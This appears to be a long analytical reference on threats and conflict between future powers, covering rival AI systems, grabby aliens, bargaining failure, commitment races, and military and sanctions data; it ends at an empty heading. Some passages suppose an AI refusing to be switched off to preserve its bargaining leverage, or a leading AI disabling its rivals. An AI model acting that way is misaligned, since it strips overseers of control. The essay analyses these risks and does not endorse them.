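| Source | Quantity | Figure | Method | Forecast or illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 2022 book | Value of the future given survival, as a share of the best | Under 1% | Personal judgement | Forecast |
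| MacAskill, quoted by Dai | The same | Near 10%, then 5–10% | Judgement after further argument | Forecast |
| John, in Tremlett | Value attained if civilisation becomes spacefaring | 0.0001% | Personal judgement | Forecast |
| John, in Tremlett | Chance of a suitably ideal kind of trade | 1 in 20 | Tentative guess | Forecast |
| *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* | Chance of a near-best future given survival | 10% | Assumed | Illustration |
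| Forethought | Chance of survival; value given survival | 80%; 10% | Assumed | Illustration |
| Forethought | Share of resources used for executed threats | 1% | Assumed | Illustration |
| DiGiovanni | Likelihood of the worst s-risks | Much lower than for human extinction | Verbal judgement | Forecast without a number |
| MacAskill, in Tremlett | Irreversible extinction of intelligent life from Earth, triggered this century | 1–5% | Personal judgement | Forecast |
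| Metaculus, cited in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* | Extinction | About 4% | Forecasting website | Forecast |
| Superforecasters, cited in the same post | Extinction | 1% | Survey | Forecast |
| Ord, cited in the same post | All existential risk this century | 16% | Personal judgement | Forecast |
| 59 leaders in the field, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% | Survey | Forecast |

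## How likely rival powers are to persist

The executed-threat share, e, is zero in any future where nobody can threaten anyone else. If p is the chance that at least two parties can threaten each other, then e equals p multiplied by the share of resources that executed threats would use in futures where they can. If p is 50%, the expected loss is half of what it would be if rivals were certain to persist. The rivals could both come from Earth, or a civilisation from Earth could meet one that began elsewhere, and the evidence on these two cases is almost entirely different.

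### One power or several

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the first case as a race between AI systems. They assume that the first very capable system will try to disable every potential rival as soon as it can, and that later systems will prepare defences. The outcome depends on how long an attack takes to prepare (A), how long a defence takes to prepare (D), and how far the second system lags behind the first (L). The second system is safe after L + D, so a single power results if A is less than L + D. How long each system takes to become capable doesn't matter, because the model assumes it is the same for both.

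Calculating a probability requires assumptions about how long the lag, attack and defence last. In one example, the lag is months while attack and defence take days, and the chance of a single power is at least 92%. In another, the lag averages 15 units of time, attack 30 and defence 3, and the chance is about 0.3%. Neither figure is a forecast, and the result is very sensitive to the inputs. In the second example, raising the average lag alone from 15 to 30 increases the chance of a single power from about 0.3% to about 75%.

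Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect conditions that favour a single power. Their main evidence is from cybersecurity. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's systems, the defence works only if both happen to find the same one. But a defender who has the resources to find nearly all the flaws will usually win, so heavier spending may shift the advantage to the defender. The lag should also shrink as more developers join the race.

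The assumption that the leader will attack seems to me the weakest part of the model. A leading government or company might be able to disable its rivals but hold back because of moral scruples or fear of retaliation. If the leader had a 70% chance of getting the opportunity, and a 50% chance of taking it when it arose, a single power would emerge this way only 35% of the time.

A single power also might not make the future better. A dictator with no rivals has nobody to threaten or compromise with, and Forethought considers concentrated power an obstacle to moral trade because a few rulers are less likely to include someone who holds the right moral view. A single government that answered to many groups could preserve moral trade while policing threats. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several powers. If one AI system in ten shares human values, a lone winner has a 10% chance of being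 friendly, whereas a large population of systems would include some that could advocate for humanity. They accept that persistent conflict could make a single power preferable.

### What a settlement before expansion would change

Even if one power controls Earth, its colonies may later become rivals. A message to the Andromeda galaxy takes about 2.5 million years, so a central government could not respond to a revolt there until long after it was over. JordanStone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that these delays make governance much harder, and that an adequate system of governance may have to be in place before the first interstellar settlement.

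His argument is about disasters that could destroy a whole galactic civilisation. If every settlement has some small chance of starting one, the chance that at least one settlement does approaches 100% as settlements and years accumulate. For example, if a million settlements each have an independent one-in-a-million chance per century, there is a 63% chance of at least one disaster in the first century. The conclusion depends on each settlement's risk staying above some minimum, because if the risk falls fast enough, the cumulative chance of a disaster can stay well below 100% forever. The example also assumes that the settlements' risks are independent, which would not be true of settlements run by copies of the same AI system.

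The same reasoning applies to breaches of a ban on threats. On a linear view, one rebel star system among billions would hardly matter unless other systems followed its example or its weapons spread, but it could matter a great deal on a bounded view that totals goods and bads separately.

JordanStone proposes, as a possible remedy, a network of AI systems that would watch the whole galaxy and act locally without waiting for instructions. If the founding powers agreed on the rules before expansion and every ship carried an AI enforcer, the same network could police threats. Several powers could then keep their own values and territories without being able to threaten one another.

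Forethought doubts that a reliable ban on threats would be stable and acceptable to all sides. Advanced AI may make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help with stability, but they can bind only parties that agree to sign. Forethought also notes that the outcome of bargaining depends on what would happen without an agreement. A party that can make frightening threats does well without one, so it may demand large concessions for giving up those threats, which would be close to extortion.

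An early settlement may require fewer concessions. Forethought suggests that many people who bargained now would get most of what they want from goods that satisfy them quickly, whereas great wealth would leave them with mainly linear preferences. Early bargainers might also sign a ban on threats because they do not yet know whether they will be making or receiving them. But a settlement among people from Earth would not bind anyone from elsewhere.

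### When separate civilisations would meet

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a simple model of when such a meeting might happen. In the model, "grabby" civilisations expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy and stop only when they run into each other. Hanson and colleagues propose them to explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early. Most stars will outlast the Sun, many by a very long time, so if their planets can support advanced life, most civilisations should appear far in the future. But if expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, later ones will have no empty space to arise in, and our early date is less surprising.

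One of the model's three inputs is the number of "hard steps" in the evolution of advanced life, meaning steps that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps grows as time to the power n, so with six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64.

Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n. On the rare planets where life completes all the steps in time, the steps and the time left over should average about the same length. About 1.1 billion years remain of Earth's habitable window of about 5.4 billion years, which implies about four steps. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which implies about twelve. After adjusting further to apply the rule to whole regions of space, Hanson and colleagues use a power of 6 as their middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

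The second input is how often these civilisations appear. The simulations produce a pattern of births but no absolute dates. To set the dates, the authors treat today, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. They think this is reasonable because humanity has some chance of starting one within about ten million years.

The third input is how fast grabby civilisations expand, inferred from the fact that we see none. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see huge regions they had altered. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so few observers see them before they arrive. Under the model, speeds below about a third of the speed of light are very unlikely.

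With a power of 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of grabby civilisations begin 15.2 to 21.2 billion years after the Big Bang. The middle half of waits before a first meeting last about 0.5 to 2.2 billion years. With a power of 12 and expansion at three-quarters the speed of light, the waits shorten to 0.2 to 0.9 billion years. Each civilisation ends up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach of Earth, 30 million is 0.15% of them, though the two counts may define a galaxy differently.

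The model has nothing to contribute on whether civilisations fight after they meet. Hanson and colleagues leave open both war and peaceful borders.

The hard steps are probably the weakest input. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) uses the joint history of life and Earth's surface to challenge the assumptions behind them. It proposes a testable alternative but doesn't claim to have falsified the hard-steps model. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) takes the view that criticism of the evolutionary assumption has reduced the grabby model's impact.

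The speed estimate is also uncertain. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without leaving much for astronomers to see, which would make an empty sky weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the changes are subtle, we can't infer the speed from current observations. In their model, though, halving the speed also halves the typical distance between civilisations, so they still meet at about the same time, with each holding about an eighth as many galaxies.

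### How many others there are

Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, rebuilds that model with broader uncertainty about its inputs. It finds that the answer depends heavily on how people should reason from the fact that they exist.

The *self-indication assumption* is that we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed, which favours theories with many observers like us. On this assumption, Cook puts the chance that we are alone in the observable universe below 0.1%. The *self-sampling assumption* is that we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who do exist in some chosen group, which favours theories that make us typical of that group. If the group is observers in civilisations that have not yet expanded, Cook puts the chance that we are alone between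 64% and 92%, depending on the starting assumption about how common life is.

Cook thinks Hanson and colleagues implicitly used the second assumption with this same group, but he fails to reproduce their conclusion that grabby civilisations lie in our future. His result depends on whether planets around stars that outlive the Sun, such as red dwarfs, can support advanced life. If they certainly can, we are early, and even the self-sampling assumption makes other grabby civilisations likely. Hanson published a reply. In the comments on the forum version of *replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Cook stood by his claim that the original argument contains an error in reasoning about observers.

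If others exist, they might leave Earth's descendants very little. Lukas Finnveden's 2019 analysis found that Earth would be first to reach only about 5% of the reachable universe on average, and that other civilisations would have taken nearly two-thirds of that 5% if Earth had not. Cook's model replicates the analysis's support for other civilisations under the self-indication assumption. One scenario in the Center on Long-Term Risk report, chosen because it fits our observations best, gives Earth about 0.1% of everything within reach. Another gives it 31%, but Cook chose that one by a rule that favours worlds where people on Earth can affect a lot of resources. The 31% figure is therefore a guide to which worlds matter most to a total utilitarian, not a forecast of Earth's share.

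### Threats across interstellar distances

Distance makes bargaining harder. At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, a territory of 100,000 to 30 million galaxies would be roughly 0.5 to 3 billion light years across. A demand sent from the centre of one territory to the centre of a similar neighbour would take at least that many years to arrive, and the reply would take as long again. The expansion of space would lengthen both journeys. Settlements on either side of a border could negotiate much faster, but they would control only a small part of either civilisation's resources unless the rest of their civilisation had committed in advance to back them.

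Distance gives less protection against executed threats than against attack. Alice can carry out a threat to mistreat animals in her own galaxies, and only the news has to reach Bob. But distance also makes it hard for Bob to check whether she has done it, and slow for her to learn whether he has given in. The opportunity to threaten distant rivals will end in about 150 billion years, when the expansion of space will confine all travel, including that of messages, to groups of galaxies that gravity holds together.

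Whether war can remove a rival depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage in space. JordanStone thinks technology will favour destruction once it reaches its limits. His clearest example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. He gives a 50% chance that it is physically possible. He also thinks self-replicating machines that hunt down civilisations are certainly possible, and gives a 75% chance that they could end a galactic civilisation. These are personal guesses, and he acknowledges that defence has typically had the advantage in war.

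Phil Torres expects most civilisations to strike first for fear that their neighbours will. Anders Sandberg has suggested that a defender might be able to destroy everything an invader could want, leaving no reason to invade. This would deter only conquest, since an attacker who mainly wanted the defender gone would be satisfied with the ruins, and vacuum decay would leave nothing for anyone.

Strong defences would make war less likely, but they would also help rivals survive longer. Each rival would be safe in its own territory and free to create things the other strongly opposes. If attack has the advantage, rivalries may end sooner because one side wins or both are destroyed. A shift towards defence could therefore reduce the losses from war and still increase e.

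### How wide the range is

Nobody has published a probability based on measured inputs that rival powers from Earth will persist. Anything from 10% to 90% seems defensible to me. Where the answer falls in that range depends mostly on how long the leader's advantage lasts and how willing the leader is to use it. A binding settlement could lower the probability.

Cook's figures imply that the chance of alien civilizations in the observable universe is over 99.9% under the self-indication assumption and 8–36% under the self-sampling assumption. Some of these civilizations would be too far away ever to meet. If we ignore this and treat rivals from Earth and rivals from elsewhere as independent, a 10% chance of the first and an 8% chance of the second give a p of about 17%. Replacing the 8% with Cook's self-indication figure raises p to almost 100%, whatever happens on Earth.

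The assumption about observers therefore affects p more than any other assumption does. It affects e less than its effect on p would suggest, because a rival that Earth's descendants first meet in a billion years, and can bargain with only slowly, has fewer chances to make a threat than one that shares their planet.

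## How likely a threat is to be made and carried out

It is puzzling why a rival would carry out a threat, however many chances they get to make one. Carrying it out would leave both Alice and Bob worse off than some deal open to them, so if they can foresee this, they ought to reach such a deal.

Political scientists face the same puzzle about war. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there are settlements that rational states would prefer to a risky and costly fight. He found essentially two reasons why their leaders might still fail to reach one. States may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

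### Why rational parties fail to agree

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein illustrates the argument with two parties competing for a pot of resources. If each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and war destroys 20% of the pot, each expects to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the pot from fighting. Any split that gives each side more than 40% is better for both than war.

This range disappears if the two sides disagree enough about who would win. If each believes it has a 70% chance, each expects 56% from fighting, and no split can give both that much. Mild overconfidence does no harm in this example. If each side believes its chance is 60%, each expects 48%, and an even split still beats war. The two estimates have to add up to more than 125% before agreement becomes impossible. (These extensions of Goldstein's example, and the arithmetic in the rest of this section unless a source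 is named for it, are this reference's own.)

The parties can't simply tell each other how strong they are, because each gets better terms if the other overestimates its strength. Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually severe between humans and AI systems. They would have no earlier wars to learn from, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war. The two sides might also analyse the same evidence in very different ways. Some of these difficulties would also affect rival human groups with AI systems of their own, though such groups would at least understand each other's human members.

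Commitment problems can cause war even when both sides agree about everything. Goldstein's main example is shifting power. Suppose A and B will divide one pot now and an equal pot later, and a war now would decide who gets both and destroy 20% of each. A has a 90% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance later. Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 pots to A and only 0.16 to B. B would gladly give A the whole first pot and 0.44 of the second to avoid war. But when they divide the second pot, B could get 0.72 of it by fighting, so B has no reason to leave A more than 0.28. A foresees that peace would bring it at most 1.28 pots, less than the 1.44 it expects from war, so it attacks now.

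AI could cause large shifts of this kind if its capabilities improve quickly or in sudden jumps. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties may be able to keep reaching agreements during gradual shifts, so sudden jumps are probably more dangerous. Some disputes are also directly about power. An AI system may refuse to let humans switch it off because agreeing would weaken it in every later negotiation. Large shifts in power seem most likely while technology is improving fast. Rivals who had all reached the limits of technology would have less reason to fear each other's growth, but they might have inherited commitments from the earlier period.

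Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes, such as a holy site, are a commitment problem and not a separate cause of war. The parties could draw lots for the site instead of fighting, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something bound them to it.

Goldstein describes another problem that could make a conflict worse after it starts. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both wage total war. A side that wages total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. With these payoffs, a party should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought that people coordinate on restraint around lines that everyone recognises, such as a coastline or the non-use of nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, so humans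 and AI systems may share fewer of these lines. Very different parties might be able to recognise a rule against ever creating suffering for leverage, although they could dispute which acts broke it.

None of these causes makes conflict certain. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war breaks out in a particular case is partly a matter of chance. Someone who could list every cause of bargaining failure would still need to estimate how often each one leads to conflict.

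### When very capable AI systems would still fight

Very capable AI systems might be much better than states at proving what they want and binding themselves to agreements. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Jesse Clifton asks whether this would keep them at peace. He assumes that each system maximises its expected utility, the average value of possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, costly conflict between such systems must come from private information, an inability to commit, or miscoordination.

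Miscoordination is a third cause of conflict, in addition to Fearon's two. Without knowing what the other has committed to, two parties may each commit to accepting only certain settlements and to punishing the other for refusing them. There may then be no settlement that both will accept. Each commitment may still have been a reasonable gamble at the time. DiGiovanni makes the same point about conflict in general in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). A conflict may have been worth risking even if everyone regrets it afterwards.

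At least one party may also not regard the conflict as a loss. It may prefer endless punishment of its rival to any settlement except its favourite, or value harming the rival for its own sake. Clifton thinks the extreme versions are quite unlikely. Milder versions would still make agreement harder by reducing the number of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

Clifton describes how AI systems could deal with private information. A system could let a rival inspect copies of it until the rival was satisfied, or two systems could build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. Inspection can be dangerous if it also reveals secrets. For example, a system might be willing to reveal its military strength but not how its best weapon works. It could agree to reveal both if the rival first committed not to use the secret against it. The two could then settle their dispute by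 a lottery that gave each the chance of winning that it would have had in a war. Clifton reports a result from his 2022 paper with DiGiovanni that parties who can make such conditional disclosures and commitments always have an efficient equilibrium, meaning a stable set of strategies that wastes nothing, though they could still fail to coordinate on it.

Clifton gives three reasons why these solutions might not be available. Designing transparent successors could take so long that a system doing it would fall behind its rivals. AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they could inspect each other or redesign themselves. And the willingness of a vast civilisation to fight might depend on so many details that a rival could learn it only by running simulations that require a great deal of computing power. The first two obstacles would matter most early on, but the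 third could last as long as the civilisations did.

Clifton points out that if parties become somewhat better at commitment, they may make more threats because those threats are more credible, which could increase the total loss from conflict. One proposal for reducing the damage is to give an AI system a surrogate goal, so that it responds to threats of something harmless exactly as it would to threats against what its overseers value.

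### A model of one threat

The following model, which is original to this reference, shows how private information can lead a rational threatener to make threats that she will sometimes have to carry out. Alice demands a payment of x from Bob and commits to causing a specific harm if he refuses. Let h be the largest payment Bob would make to avoid the harm. Bob knows h, but Alice doesn't, and she considers it equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Carrying out the threat would cost her c.

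Bob pays if h is more than x, which has probability 1 − x. Otherwise he refuses and Alice executes the threat, which has probability x. Her expected gain is

x(1 − x) − cx

The first term is her expected revenue, and the second is the expected cost of execution. The gain is greatest when x, which is also the chance of execution, equals (1 − c)/2. That chance is 50% if execution costs nothing, 40% if c is 0.2 and 25% if c is 0.5.

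Alice isn't making a mistake in any of these cases. At c = 0.2, she demands 0.4 and expects to gain 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. If she demanded 0.1, she would execute only 10% of her threats, but her expected gain would fall to 0.07.

If Alice knew h, she would demand just under h every time, Bob would always pay, and she would never carry out the threat. But Bob would lose 0.5 on average, all of it in payments, compared with 0.32 when only he knows h and c is 0.2 (0.24 in payments and 0.08 in harm). Targets therefore have a reason to keep their values secret.

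Voluntary disclosure would be better for Bob than having no secrets. If he can prove his h, he should do so when it is below 0.4, since he would otherwise refuse and suffer the harm, and Alice would rather take a smaller payment than spend resources on carrying out the threat. She can then conclude that anyone who discloses nothing has an h of at least 0.4. Her best demand from them is still 0.4, and they all pay. Alice no longer executes any threats, and Bob loses no more than before. But he gains from disclosing only if Alice then demands less than h, so even a small risk in revealing the information could put him off.

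Partial information also makes execution less likely. If Alice knows that h is between 0.2 and 1, her best demand is still 0.4, but the chance of execution falls from 40% to 25%. If she knows that h is between 0.4 and 1, she demands 0.4 and every target pays. This last result depends on the assumption that h can't be below a known minimum. If a few targets barely cared about the harm, some executions would remain.

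The chance that a threat is executed can't be used directly as e, the share of resources that executed threats use. When c is 0.5, Alice executes 25% of her threats and uses an average of 0.125 in resources per threat made. When c is 0.1, she executes 45% but uses only 0.045, while the average harm per threat rises from 0.03 to 0.10. Threats that take fewer resources to execute can therefore use less in total and do more damage, which is one reason e and k, the weight of bads, might not be independent.

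### Whether refusing would stop threats

One common argument for optimism is that capable agents would refuse to give in to threats and others would know this, so nobody would bother to threaten them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, has defended this view. It relies on agents considering how their policy will affect the behaviour of others. Giving in may look better once a threat has arrived, but an agent known for giving in will receive more threats.

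A policy of this kind needn't mean always refusing. One approach to commitment that Clifton thinks worth studying is Yudkowsky's solution for bargaining between agents with different standards of fairness. Suppose two people have $10 to divide, and get nothing if they disagree. One thinks $5 each is fair, and the other demands $6. The first can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. Demanding $6 then yields slightly less than $5 on average, so the second person would do better to ask for $5, but the two will still usually reach a deal if the demand is $6.

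The same approach works for threats in the model. If c is 0.2 and Alice demands x = 0.4, she loses on average by threatening if the chance of payment is below c/(x + c), or one third. Bob could therefore pay just under a third of the time without making it profitable to threaten him. If c is zero, any chance of payment makes the threat worthwhile, so he would have to refuse every time to deter her.

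Now suppose that a fraction q of targets never pay, and the rest still pay whenever h is more than x. Alice can't tell the two groups apart. Her best demand is still (1 − c)/2, because the refusers respond in the same way whatever she demands. Her expected gain becomes

(1 − q)(1 + c)²/4 − c

This is zero when q is ((1 − c)/(1 + c))². At c = 0.2, threats stop once q reaches about 44%. At q = 30%, threats are still worth making, and Alice executes 58% of them.

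| Cost of execution (c) | Executions if q = 0 | Refusers needed to stop threats | Executions just before threats stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 67% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 44% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 11% | 33% |

More refusal therefore makes things worse until there is enough of it to stop threats entirely. Harm rises faster than the number of executions. When nobody refuses on principle, the targets who refuse are those who mind the harm least, but some principled refusers would be hurt very badly. At c = 0.2, the average harm per threat is 0.08 when nobody refuses on principle and about 0.21 when 30% of targets do.

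Refusing also leaves the individual worse off while threats continue. At c = 0.2, someone who never pays loses 0.5 on average, compared with 0.32 for someone who pays when it is worth it. Everyone benefits if enough targets refuse, but each target would prefer that others do it. Tobias Baumann, in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, sees this as a general problem with measures against extortion, because most agents have an interest in them but each can leave the work to others.

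Retaliation lowers the share of refusers needed to stop threats. In one of Baumann's examples, Alice can press a button that destroys $10,000 of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself. Bob then gets a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. If those amounts are the largest harms Bob could suffer in the model, retaliation raises c from 0.05 to about 0.23, and the required share of refusers falls from 82% to 40%. But any threat Alice still carries out now triggers Bob's retaliation, which does further harm.

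### Racing to commit first

A policy of refusal can deter Alice only if she takes it into account before she commits. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents may have strong reasons to commit before learning what others will do. His argument is about agents who choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. They give in to credible threats and make threats when they expect the target to give in. Among such agents, the first to commit can control the others' behavior.

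He compares this to Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash. The outcome depends on which driver learns of the other's commitment before choosing, and that is not always the driver who chooses later.

Commitments meant only to resist bullying can also lead to war. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but that calculate fairness in slightly different ways. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose that if the first party gains a, the second can gain at most 1 − a². The Nash solution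 gives the first party 0.58, and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives it 0.62. If the first insists on 0.62 and the second won't let it have more than 0.58, this difference of 0.04 could lead to a war in which both sides lose far more.

Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he answers two objections to the concern. The first is that brutal threats and costly fights are rare in human society. He replies that such fights do occur among humans, especially where nobody is in charge, that an AI system could make a devastating commitment just by changing its own code, and that some AI systems might be harder to retaliate against than any human. The second objection is that a capable system would see the danger and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo thinks it might commit before it was wise enough to choose well, because waiting to think carefully gives rivals time to commit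 first.

Agents who follow Yudkowsky's kind of policy are not consequentialists in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, because they respond to how a threat arose. It is uncertain whether AI systems will reason this way. The refusal argument also leaves a symmetry unresolved. Bob wants to decide to refuse whatever Alice does, so that she will leave him alone, but Alice has the same reason to decide to threaten and punish whatever Bob does, so that he will give in. DiGiovanni argues that "updatelessness", following the policy that looked best before learning about one's situation, doesn't remove this incentive. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but thinks some common arguments for this are overconfident.

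In the model, whether universal refusal reduces executions depends on how many threateners commit first, without checking how targets will respond. Suppose that c = 0.2, some threateners commit this way to a demand of 0.4, and the rest threaten only if they expect to gain. If targets pay whenever h is more than 0.4, all the threateners make threats and execute 40% of them. If every target refuses, only the threateners who didn't check make threats, but they execute all of them. Universal refusal therefore reduces the number of executions only if fewer than 40% of threateners commit without checking. It reduces the total harm only if fewer than 16% do, because the average harm per execution is 0.5 when everyone refuses and 0.2 when only the targets who mind it least refuse.

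Targets who refuse would also avoid making payments. Counting these savings, targets are better off refusing if fewer than 64% of threateners commit blindly. So if the share is between 16% and 64%, targets have good reason to refuse even though refusing increases the harm from executed threats. We therefore can't conclude that e will be low just because we expect targets to refuse.

The optimistic case also seems harder to prove than some of its supporters expected. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, makes that case, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thought the proposed solution might keep slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster. Even that would help parties whose demands differed by a few percentage points, like those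 in the fairness example.

### Repeated play, reputation and inspection

The model includes only one threat and no onlookers. In reality, Alice and Bob might meet many times. If Bob refuses a demand of 0.4, Alice may learn that h is below 0.4 and ask for less next time, which would make execution less likely. But Bob might then refuse demands he would otherwise accept, in order to look harder to hurt, and that would make execution more likely.

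Reputation matters to both sides. Baumann notes that giving in encourages others to make threats, so Bob can lose much more by paying than the amount demanded. Let s be this additional loss. Bob now pays only if h is more than x + s, Alice's best demand is (1 − c − s)/2, and the chance of execution is (1 − c + s)/2. With c and s both at 0.2, she demands 0.3 and executes 50% of her threats, compared with 40% when s is 0, and her expected gain falls from 0.16 to 0.05. Alice stops making threats when s reaches about 0.31, so, as with firm refusers, a stronger reason to refuse at first increases executions and then ends them.

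Executing a threat also affects Alice's reputation. It may scare off potential trading partners, which raises c, but it may also make her next threat more credible, which lowers c. If the benefit to her future threats exceeded the immediate loss, c would be negative, and she would execute more than half of her threats. Baumann expects executing threats to hurt a threatener's reputation in most cases, but he isn't confident.

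If the parties could inspect each other's code, the results could change more than from anything else the model omits, but the effect depends on what they can see. If Alice can see which targets never pay, she will threaten only the others. At c = 0.2 and q = 30%, she would then execute threats against 28% of all targets instead of 58%. Each refuser would also be safe even if few others refused, so refusal would probably spread. If Bob can prove his h but not his policy, fewer threats are executed, for the reasons given earlier, but he may still lose resources to extortion.

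If both can see everything, neither clearly has the advantage. Alice may decide not to threaten Bob because she sees that he will refuse, or Bob may give in because he sees that she is bound to carry out her threat. Baumann finds no clear solution even for agents who can simulate each other perfectly. He also describes an argument that when only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor benefits, because it can make a commitment that the better predictor will recognise and adapt to. An AI system that could predict its rivals perfectly might therefore be easier to threaten than one that couldn't, unless it had already committed to refusing.

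## How often threats are carried out in practice

In the worked model, Alice always carries out her threat when Bob refuses, so the chance of execution (25–50% in the simplest cases) is the same as the chance of refusal. Real threateners can bluff. Their execution rate is the share of threats that targets refuse, multiplied by the share of refused threats that the threatener goes on to carry out. If targets refuse 60% of threats and threateners follow through on half of those, 30% end in execution. Records of past threats are much better at measuring refusal than follow-through. (Unless a source is named for it, the arithmetic in this section is this reference's own.)

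### Military threats between states

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 episodes in which one or more states demanded that another state change something and threatened military force if it didn't. Political scientists call such threats compellent, to distinguish them from deterrent threats, which aim to keep things as they are. The demand must be explicit and concern a material change, such as withdrawing from territory. Sechser excludes threats made during a war and threats against rebel groups.

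The targets complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41%. In the other 59%, they refused or complied only in part. The model predicts a 50% refusal rate when challengers lose nothing by carrying out threats and no target refuses on principle. The observed rate is higher, but it is inflated because it counts partial compliance as refusal.

Sechser's article doesn't report how often challengers used force after a refusal. The dataset records whether the challenger used violence at any point in the episode, but this includes limited force used to show resolve before the target gave in. Leaving those cases aside, challengers could have executed at most about 59% of their threats, which is the share that didn't succeed in full. If they followed through on a quarter of these, they executed 15% of all threats, and if they followed through on three-quarters, 44%.

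Many of these threats also differ from Alice's in that carrying them out can get the threatener what it demanded. More than half of the episodes involved territory, and a state that invades after a refusal may end up with the land it asked for. In 1990, Saddam Hussein rejected an American demand, backed by the threat of force, to leave Kuwait, and the United States and its allies then drove his army out. Alice gains nothing like this by mistreating animals. People would therefore probably carry out threats that can only hurt the target less often than states carry out military threats, unless they had bound themselves to follow through.

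Some challengers may even hope for a refusal. Sechser's dataset includes threats that were probably insincere, because insincerity is often clear only in hindsight. Some of these threats are bluffs, and others are pretexts for an attack. Austria's ultimatum to Serbia in 1914, a few years before the dataset begins, seems to have been a pretext. If the challenger would have attacked anyway, the attack counts as harm from war but not as an executed threat, so it doesn't belong in e.

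### Economic sanctions

Sanctions provide more cases. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a dataset of 1,412 cases in which states threatened sanctions, imposed them, or did both. Its definition of a threat is much broader than the one in Sechser's dataset. The sender only has to declare that sanctions are possible and identify the behaviour it objects to, so a remark by an official or a draft law can be enough.

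Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases (60%) and only threatened them in the other 567 (40%). They carried out less than 60% of their threats, because in some of the 845 cases they imposed sanctions without threatening them first.

The results also allow a rough estimate of how often senders bluffed. Morgan and colleagues count 576 successes, including negotiated settlements, and 262 of these came at the threat stage. Subtracting those 262 from the 567 cases that never went beyond a threat leaves 305 threats that, as far as the records show, led to neither a concession nor sanctions. The table shows what this implies under different assumptions about how many of the 845 sanctions followed a threat.

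| Share of sanctions that followed a threat | Threats that won a concession or settlement without sanctions | Threats executed | Threats with neither result | Follow-through on threats that didn't succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 34% | 27% | 39% | 41% |
| 50% | 26% | 43% | 31% | 58% |
| 100% | 19% | 60% | 22% | 73% |

The dataset marks which cases included a threat, so a count could replace these assumptions. The last column would still be uncertain, because 388 cases were still ongoing or have unknown outcomes, and some of the 305 threats may have won concessions that nobody recorded. If so, senders bluffed less often than the table suggests.

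Bargaining continues after a state carries out a threat of sanctions. Of the 576 successes, 314 came after the sender had imposed sanctions. About half of all cases were over within a year. In the model, Alice inflicts all the harm at once, but a state that imposes sanctions can lift them as soon as the target concedes. If future threateners could also stop partway, each executed threat would use fewer resources and do less harm than announced, so e would be lower for the same number of executions.

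As with military threats, a government that threatens sanctions may want to impose them anyway. Nearly half of the cases (48%) were purely about trade, and a government's own industries may want a tariff because it can benefit them.

### Threats missing from the records

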